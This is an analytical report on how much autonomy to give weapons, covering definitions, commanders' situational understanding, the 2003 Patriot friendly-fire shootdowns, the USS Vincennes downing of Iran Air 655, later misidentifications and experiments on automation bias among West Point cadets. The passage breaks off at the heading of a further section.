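# How much autonomy to give a weapon: operational need against the commander's situational understanding

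## What a commander must understand, and why weapons are given autonomy

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. Cheaper drones and better image recognition have since made it feasible to give offensive weapons the same ability.

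An autonomous weapon can react faster than a person, keep working after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and fight in numbers too large for human operators to steer. But its user may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news channel Anews explains. How much autonomy a weapon should have therefore depends on what a commander needs to know before using force, and on how much of that the commander can still know when the weapon has the autonomy that military needs call for.

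### Degrees of autonomy

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Much of the debate borrows its terms from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, which defines autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting targets and engaging them. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack. Engaging it means using force against it, and one use of force against one target is an engagement.

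A weapon's autonomy does not depend on how intelligent it is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, illustrated this for diplomats in its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) by comparing a toaster with a mine. Both are very simple automatic devices, and what matters is the difference in their tasks. A weapon can select and engage targets on its own without any artificial intelligence, while a pilot can perform both functions for a very sophisticated drone.

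The Department of Defense separates the degrees of autonomy by what the person still does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.
- A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- An autonomous weapon without supervision does the same with nobody able to step in.

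The department's word "autonomous" covers the last two, so a weapon with a person at the stop button is still an autonomous weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks a designated target, which is a particular object that a person has picked out, while an autonomous weapon looks for a target class, which is a kind of object. Under the directive, a particular flotilla of enemy vessels can be a specific target group, but a model of tank cannot. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if its crew fires it so that the chosen target is probably the only one in view when the seeker switches on. The label therefore depends partly on what the crew knows. If the crew fires the same missile into waters where they have lost track of the shipping, it no longer meets this condition.

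Public debate mostly uses three other phrases. A person is "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for approval, "on the loop" when the machine carries on unless the person stops it, and "out of the loop" when the person can no longer intervene. These phrases roughly match the three degrees, but they are misleading.

Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" don't specify the task. Someone who fires a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop for choosing the target and out of it for everything afterwards. The labels also seem to describe the machine itself, when they often describe an order or a habit of the people using it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches, but Anduril's chief executive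 said in 2023 that the operator has to approve each strike.

The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" don't describe what the person knows, which is their most serious flaw for a commander. A commander who studies an empty stretch of sea for a week and then releases a weapon there that can't be recalled is out of the loop, but probably understands the attack better than an operator who is in the loop and approves a strike after a glance at a screen.

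People also disagree about what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike as a weapon in its own right. On that view, a weapon could choose every target even if a person fired every missile by hand.

### What a commander has to know

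Situational awareness means knowing what is going on around you. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automation, divided it into three levels, and *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) illustrates them with a tactical commander. At the lowest level, perception, the commander knows the location, type and capabilities of enemy and friendly forces. At the second, comprehension, the commander understands how, for example, the appearance of several enemy aircraft affects his or her own objectives. At the third, projection, the commander uses what those aircraft are doing now to predict where and how they will attack.

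In its 2019 doctrine on command and control, the U.S. Army asks for something more, which it calls situational understanding: the result of applying analysis and judgment to information to see how the parts of a situation relate. Staffs process raw observations into information and analyse that into knowledge, but only human judgment turns knowledge into understanding. A later Army manual (2023) gives an example. A company commander sees an enemy platoon move into an assault position and takes it for the front of the main attack. The battalion commander, who has reports from elsewhere, takes it for a feint. Both have perceived the platoon correctly, so a better sensor on the spot would not settle which of them is right.

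For a decision to use force, this comes down to five matters.

- What the target is: whether the object is the thing the commander wants to hit, and whether it is still a military one.
- Who is near it, above all civilians, and what the blast would do to them.
- What else the force is doing. Friendly aircraft may be crossing the area or a patrol may have moved, and ignorance here leads to fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake.
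- How the weapon behaves. Puscas reports that a user needs a sound mental model of the system before using it, including whether it is performing as it should. Decoys, jamming and software errors all belong here, since a weapon that works on the test range may fail against an enemy who is trying to fool it.
- How soon any of this will change.

Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation the commander selected no longer exists. The American definitions leave open whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

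The law of war requires only some of this knowledge. Distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, requires knowing what the target is. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, so it requires knowing who is nearby and what the strike contributes to the wider operation. The duty to take feasible precautions includes checking the target and choosing means that spare civilians, which requires some understanding of how the weapon behaves and how old the information is. These three rules protect civilians, whereas commanders keep track of friendly troops for military reasons, to avoid fratricide.

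A commander does not need complete knowledge. The U.S. Army tells its officers that they can never eliminate uncertainty, and that the art of command lies in balancing acting now on imperfect information against acting later on better information. It rules out gambling, which it defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. That test concerns risk to the commander's own troops, but it carries over to a weapon that may hit someone else.

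Commanders often delegate decisions and remain accountable for the results, which a defender of autonomous weapons could cite as a precedent. But the U.S. Army expects a subordinate to follow the plan only until it no longer suits the situation, and then to act on what the commander was trying to achieve. A weapon that can't be recalled carries out its instructions even when the situation changes, unless its designers foresaw the change. It also leaves no subordinate in a position to notice that the commander has misread the situation.

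### Five operational needs

An operational need is a military reason for giving a weapon autonomy.

Speed is the oldest and least disputed reason to give a weapon autonomy. Rockets and missiles fired in a salvo arrive too fast, and in numbers too large, for people to approve each interception. In 2015, CNAS counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode for such attacks. Crews used them narrowly, to protect bases and crewed vehicles, and could walk over and disable a system that ignored their commands.

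Jamming creates a need for weapons that can work without a radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, each drone carried software that could adjust its flight path after it lost its pilot's signal. The pilots had still chosen the final target groups on their screens. A broken link does not by itself require a weapon that selects targets. CNAS noted that an uncrewed aircraft can strike fixed targets that people approved beforehand, much as a cruise missile does, and that a person can approve a new target over a connection as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem. The need for autonomous selection arises when the link is gone altogether and the target moves, or when the aircraft must defend itself.

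Weapons are also given autonomy for reach and endurance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes uncrewed vessels that cross deep ocean at a few knots, where almost nothing happens for long periods and no person can stay attentive. These vessels carry out surveillance, but an operator would have the same trouble staying attentive to an armed vessel hunting submarines, and a lapse would have worse consequences.

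The need politicians now talk about most is for large numbers of weapons. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said the military needed "both quality and quantity", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Cheap weapons give an army quantity only if it does not need a pilot for each one, so Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under a single operator.

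Protecting one's own people is the most obvious of the five needs. According to the same report, drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, and striking from a distance reduces the risk to pilots and aircrews. But remote control is enough to provide that protection, so it becomes a reason for autonomy only in combination with another need, usually the need to keep operating when the communications link is broken.

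CNAS named another motive, the fear that rivals will build autonomous weapons first. That fear may explain why a country develops them, but it gives a commander no reason to prefer one degree of autonomy over another in a particular attack.

### Three moments at which a commander can understand

Before launch, the commander has time to study the area, find out where civilians and friendly units are, take legal advice and set limits on where and for how long the weapon may search. This knowledge is more often about an area and a type of target than about a specific object, and it starts to go out of date once the weapon is launched.

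While the weapon flies or waits for a target, a person with a working link to it can follow events and call it off if, for example, they see that a bus has stopped beside the target.

At the moment of engagement, someone can look at the object itself and judge whether it is what the commander meant to attack. This judgment uses the most specific and recent information available, but it also allows the least time to think.

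The operational needs for autonomy reduce different parts of the commander's understanding. When a weapon must react quickly, nobody can assess the situation at the moment of engagement, because the missile arrives before they could finish looking. If the link is broken, the commander cannot follow the situation after launch. Long range and endurance make knowledge from before launch unreliable, since a weapon that searches for hours will meet a situation that nobody has seen. When one person supervises many weapons, they can still watch throughout, but each weapon gets only a few seconds of their attention. Keeping soldiers out of danger reduces understanding least, because a camera replaces the close-up view of the target as long as the link holds.

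Commanders who lose one chance to exercise judgment can usually compensate at another point. A ship's crew that cannot judge each incoming missile can clear the surrounding airspace beforehand and stay ready to switch the weapon off. The hard cases combine several operational needs for autonomy. When a large swarm flies a long distance under jamming, the commander has only the information available before launch, which is out of date by the time the swarm arrives.

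Devitt proposes putting far more work into the period before launch. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide on their medical treatment for a time when they can no longer do so. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" after long experience with the system in trials and simulation. The simulation would slow down fast engagements and speed up slow ones until people could follow each decision. Careful reasoning can't be rushed, and this approach would let commanders do it while they have time.

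The analogy is weaker in one respect. A doctor reads the patient's directive at the bedside and can see that the illness is not the one the patient had in mind, but nobody does this for the weapon when the link is down. The usefulness of an advance directive therefore depends on how well the commander can predict conditions where the weapon will fight, which is considerably easier over open ocean than in a town. Devitt proposes the directive only as a method and leaves others to set the legal and operational limits for each weapon.

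### When autonomy adds understanding

Autonomy does not always reduce situational understanding. Studies of reconnaissance drones, which Puscas cites, found that operators wanted to "fly the camera" rather than the aircraft. Designers responded by automating control of roll, pitch and yaw, so operators could concentrate on what was on the ground. An armed drone that circles over a road and sends back pictures also gives its commander more information than an artillery shell fired at the same road. The U.S. Army notes that automated systems can sort volumes of data that would overload people.

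These gains come mostly from autonomy in flying, watching and sorting. Autonomy in selecting targets takes the decision away from the commander, but an army can automate much of the other work without automating much target selection. Designers can therefore adjust the trade-off between these gains and the commander's control, within the limits imposed by jamming and time pressure.

The drawback of these gains is that people come to rely on the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only watch an automated process, which makes them slow to take over. Endsley, quoted by Puscas, summarizes the research as showing that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take control when they must.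 If she is right, supervisors will be least prepared to intervene when the most reliable weapons err.

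## Air defence: Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

The case for a weapon that fires without waiting for a person is clearest in missile defence. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, has had an automatic mode for this purpose since it entered service in 1984. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three people aboard. People deciding for themselves made a worse mistake in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 aboard.

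### How long a person has to decide

Suppose a battery's radar detects an incoming object 60 km away, and the interceptor has to hit it 15 km from the battery. The interceptor flies at 1.2 km per second, and the radar needs 5 seconds to form a track, a continuous record of the object's position and motion. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

If the object flies straight at the battery at *v* km per second, it reaches the interception point after 45/*v* seconds. The battery must launch 12.5 seconds before that, since the interceptor needs 15/1.2 seconds to get there, and the track has already used up 5 seconds. The person gets what remains:

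decision time = 45/*v* − 12.5 − 5 seconds

| | Missile at 1.5 km/s | Aircraft at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 60 km to 15 km | 30 s | 180 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −12.5 s | −12.5 s |
| Forming the track | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for a person | 12.5 s | 162.5 s |

The same battery therefore has much less time to respond to a missile than to an aircraft. In 12.5 seconds, an operator can press a button or hold back, but can't ring headquarters. If four missiles arrive together, one operator has about three seconds for each. A missile travelling at 2.6 km per second leaves no time to decide. With about 160 seconds, the crew can question an approaching aircraft by radio signal, ask a neighbouring unit what it sees, and watch whether the aircraft turns away.

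Doubling the radar's detection range to 120 km helps, but it gives the operator only 40 more seconds against the missile, which is not enough to change the problem. Altitude can matter as much as speed. A cruise missile flying at the aircraft's 250 metres per second, but so low that the radar first detects it at 25 km, leaves the crew 22.5 seconds.

A crew has to know what an object is before it knows how much time it has to respond. Software usually identifies the object, and if it labels an aircraft as a missile, the crew will act as though it had only the few seconds a missile would allow.

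### Patriot's two modes

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

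Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to mistake for one another. Studies that Hawley took part in before 1984 supported the view that the algorithms were too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

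The 1991 Gulf War changed this practice. Crews switched to automatic mode because intercepting Iraqi Scud missiles was too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no disaster followed, and the army came home with more confidence in the mode than he thought it deserved. He also objected that the mode was nearly all-or-nothing, because once a crew had switched it on, they had few chances to influence what the system would engage.

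The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. In both shootdowns that followed, the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

### The RAF Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, a Patriot missile hit Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 as it returned from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was just under 18,000 feet and had started to descend. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the RAF board of inquiry that reconstructed the event.

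Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of any reply to the battery's identification signal. The army had drawn the criteria from the many types of anti-radiation missile in service around the world, so they were very broad, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

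In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground unit sends a query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The battery sent an encrypted query, Mode 4, and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, and the board judged that this made the accident more likely.

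The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link to show them the wider airspace and could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically.

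The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had covered generic threats and spent little time on false alarms. The board found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

It is less clear which mode the battery was in. The ministry's summary describes a crew that decided to launch and did so. Hawley blames the army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns, and by his account the system was still in that mode after this one. The two accounts differ on whether the crew authorized the launch or failed to stop it. In either case, the crew had the same minute to decide, and their main evidence was a symbol that the software had chosen.

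American and British investigators also emphasised different causes. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. It found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, doctrine and training, isolation and IFF procedures. The British account is more useful to a commander because transponders will sometimes fail, and the other factors determine whether a failure is fatal.

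### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may have mistaken it for an Iraqi one. The Defense Science Board says the pilot did mistake the battery for an enemy system.

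Much less is public about the battery's side. CENTCOM said at the time that it was investigating, and the published accounts do not say what the software identified the F-16 as. The Los Angeles Times describes the lock as preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, but it gives no source, so the claim is weak evidence. If it is true, nobody was at the controls to look at the track or stop a launch, so the amount of time available made no difference.

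The pilot was also short of time. He knew that a radar had locked on to him and that a missile might follow, but he had no quick way to find out whose radar it was. Benjamin Lambeth, an air-power analyst quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reports that some other aircrews in the same danger had to release chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the airborne radar controllers to get a Patriot to break its lock. Pilots who could not predict what a battery would do had reason to treat it as a threat.

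### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a person to check targets before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but told batteries to put their launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. The software would still pick out targets, but a person would have to return a launcher to ready status before it could fire. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in early April 2003.

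The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

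The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. There was no missile for the seeker to find, but a US Navy F/A-18 was in the area. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

CENTCOM's investigation instead concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an incoming missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. In Hawley's account, the crews fired at a false track and probably never knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. Better identification of aircraft would fix the error CENTCOM describes, but it would not prevent a false track from causing a crew to fire an interceptor into airspace where friendly aircraft are flying.

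Hawley does not say how long the engagement took, but says that ballistic missile interceptions happen too fast for a person to take part directly. An army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight. In the illustrative budget above, the interceptor's whole flight takes 12.5 seconds, during which the director would have had to work out why a missile had launched when he had not meant to launch one.

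### Rare enemies and common friends

Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board rated eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged.

With a ratio like that, even a very small error rate becomes a serious problem. If the system mistakes a friendly flight for a missile once in 20,000 flights, then over 41,000 flights it raises about two false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly one alarm in five is false. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is the same proportion. The figure of one in 20,000 is only a rough guide to the real error rate, since some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several batteries.

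How far a crew should trust the alarm therefore depends on what else is in the sky. When dozens of missiles are arriving and friendly aircraft have stayed away, nearly every alarm is real and people die if the crew hesitates. In Iraq in 2003, crews needed to question the alarm more, but their training stayed the same. The board wrote that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", that operators had learned to trust the software, and that a heavy missile attack would have required such a design.

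### Training and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that it mostly can't, because people find it very hard to stay alert for long periods in which nothing unusual happens. The out-of-the-loop problem, which researchers have also studied in laboratory experiments, slows them when they have to step in.

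Hawley says that the army made things worse after 1991 by reducing its crews' experience and training. The army's own board of inquiry criticized the training for replacing critical thinking with "rote drills". Crews learned to follow a procedure that assumed the software was right. In Hawley's view, such operators become as brittle as the algorithms they supervise, because neither can cope with a situation that nobody prepared them for.

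He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon. American rules already required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he found that decision makers considered "a warm body" at the console sufficient. This is a serious problem for any policy that relies on a human supervisor. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could formally have stopped the engagement, but they had learned not to.

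Hawley has a stake in this account because his 1992 paper for the army warned against the course it was taking, and the 2003 shootdowns confirmed the warning. He reports that a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything". The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and automatic operation, so the main point does not depend on his word. Hawley also makes a stronger claim, that people may not be able to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The board did not go that far, and recommended giving operators more control.

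### Iran Air 655

Aboard the USS Vincennes, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. When their radio warnings got no reply, Captain Will Rogers gave permission to fire.

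The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system with the crew's accounts. The recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but during the last minutes crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. Fogarty estimated that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and making his decision, which is longer than the aircraft in the illustrative budget allows.

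The investigation concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led crew members to distort the data without realizing it. One operator reported an identification code that suggested a military aircraft, and others then interpreted the remaining evidence to fit it. Fogarty's report called this "scenario fulfillment". The ship's equipment did not help them notice the mistake, because the large displays showed where an aircraft was but not its altitude, which operators read as a number on a small separate screen. During the gunfight, they had to compare that number with an earlier one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

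The psychologist Gary Klein later suggested that the crew may have been given the altitude of the wrong aircraft. During the encounter, Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked for the old number would have got that aircraft's altitude. If that happened, the automation contributed to the error, and stress was not the whole explanation.

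The shootdown led the US Navy to fund a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers trained teams to pass on information before being asked. They also built experimental displays that plotted an aircraft's altitude over time and listed the evidence for and against the crew's current assessment. Both measures leave the decision with people and are meant to keep an early mistake from distorting how they interpret later information.

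### Whether the two cases cancel out

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines Iran Air 655 together with the Patriot shootdowns and the downing of two other airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. The Patriot crews in Kuwait followed software that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew in the Gulf misread software that was right. Taken together, the two cases might seem to give a commander no lesson about how much autonomy to allow.

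We can test this by asking what would have happened in each case under a different mode. If the Vincennes had been set to fire automatically at hostile tracks and had used the crew's labels, it would still have fired, because the crew had already labelled the airliner hostile. A rule that checked for a climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved the airliner, but the same rule could have been used to warn the crew, leaving them to decide whether to fire.

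If the Tornado's battery was in automatic mode, switching to semi-automatic might well have changed nothing. The crew would have seen the same symbol, with the same training and no more information about the airspace, and would probably have authorized the launch. For the F/A-18, however, the mode was decisive. In semi-automatic mode, the order to bring launchers to ready would not have fired a missile, because someone would still have had to authorize a shot at the false track.

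The Tornado and airliner shootdowns show that human control over firing does not prevent mistakes when the operator lacks independent information or misreads it. The F/A-18 shootdown shows that automatic firing removes the human decision that could have kept a misunderstood order from causing harm.

The errors also differed in how far they could spread. Any Patriot battery with the same broad criteria could have made the same mistake about an aircraft that descended towards it and failed to answer its signal. The mistake aboard the Vincennes stayed on one ship, and the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same airliner, judged that it was no threat. A second crew can catch a human error of this kind, whereas a second battery with the same software may only repeat it. But an army can correct a software criterion in every battery at once, while it has to train each crew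 separately and then train its replacements too.

The strongest argument for autonomy, that some targets leave a person only seconds to act, also does not apply to these cases. Patriot's automatic mode exists for such targets, but the Tornado and the airliner were flying at aircraft speeds. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute and would probably have avoided the error by waiting. Captain Rogers had more than three minutes, although an F-14 would have become more dangerous to his ship with every second he waited. Neither case is evidence against automatic fire at a real ballistic missile.

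A sensible rule would allow automatic fire when a target leaves only seconds to respond and require a person to decide when it leaves minutes. Air-defence forces already adjust how freely crews may fire through standing orders called weapons control statuses. But the rule would not have saved Lieutenant White, because the Patriot that killed him was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. It also needs to keep friendly aircraft out of the airspace where automatic interceptors may fly. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason, and the RAF board found that the Tornado might have taken another route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

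### What changed after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went to the opposite extreme and withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They could engage only with specific permission from the air force's controlling authority. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. The air force still held engagement authority over Patriot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

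The army also made more lasting changes. It added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch and came to accept that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers the most important change. Instructors now put trainees through incidents like those of 2003 and teach them to question how the system classified a track.

He found that the army still had not substantially lengthened its training, and that routine personnel practices still moved soldiers out of the control station before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. The changes allowed operators to doubt the machine, but mostly did not give them the years of practice they would need to do so well in under a minute.

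Hawley does not oppose automatic firing and warns that crews can also trust a system too little. In a mass missile attack, operators who insist on checking each engagement will be overwhelmed. He wants crews to build trust by experiencing when the system fails, and to train on hard cases. He also wants developers to test prototypes with expert operators early enough to change the design.

British recommendations dealt with the aircraft. The commander of the RAF's Strike Command called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covers every way the Tornado's IFF system could fail. The Tornado's crew had not known about the fault, so they could not use the existing procedures for aircraft without IFF.

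### Misidentifications from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles at US ships for months, and someone had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to the same Air Force Times article, the carrier group's staff first realised something was seriously wrong when their legal adviser noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile. The navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that a second jet had a near miss.

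Like the crew of the Vincennes, the Patriot crew was under attack and had good reason to expect what they thought they saw. Cruise missiles make the shortage of time worse than it was in 2003, because they can fly low enough to be visible only briefly. They can also fly at an aircraft's speed, so a rule that sorts targets by speed alone would misclassify them as aircraft.

In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was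 believed to be responsible. If they are right, the incident differs from those of 2003, because a pilot made the error and Patriot's automatic mode had no part in it. CENTCOM declined to comment on the fighter's suspected role while its investigation was under way.

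## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Rules for supervised weapons assume that a person who watches a machine, or approves what it proposes, understands enough to stop it when it is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had that role. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students doing simulated control tasks. People who form their own judgment before they see the machine's answer do fairly well, but those who only watch tend to do worse when the machine fails, especially if it had been making the decisions.

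Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. An example of omission is the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet on take-off from Detroit, which only one person aboard survived. The crew had not set the flaps correctly or checked them by hand, and the warning system they relied on had failed. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

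### West Point cadets and an AI adviser

The best recent evidence on military users comes from an aircraft-identification task that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, performed in May 2025 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

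Once the cadet had answered, a supposed team member usually offered an identification. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They decided at random whether its advice was right. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

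To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and members of the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because the total appears to include the rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

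Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when testing was said to be still under way (4.6%). The young members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets. Their response to the testing descriptions resembles the calibrated trust that armies want, but in the experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was correct, and the cadets had no way to check the claim about testing.

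The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets against bad advice does not make them more open to good advice. But they count participants as rejecting advice whenever they kept their first answer. Judging by the number of rounds, this count seems to include people whose first answer was already correct, so true aversion was probably much lower.

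It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so some of what the researchers call bias in the public may have been sensible. However, adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. The cadets also all attended an American academy and took the test three years after the public did, when people had more experience of AI.

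The participants were students in their early twenties, not officers with months of experience at a console. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and completing it earned them a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers.

### A larger test with the public

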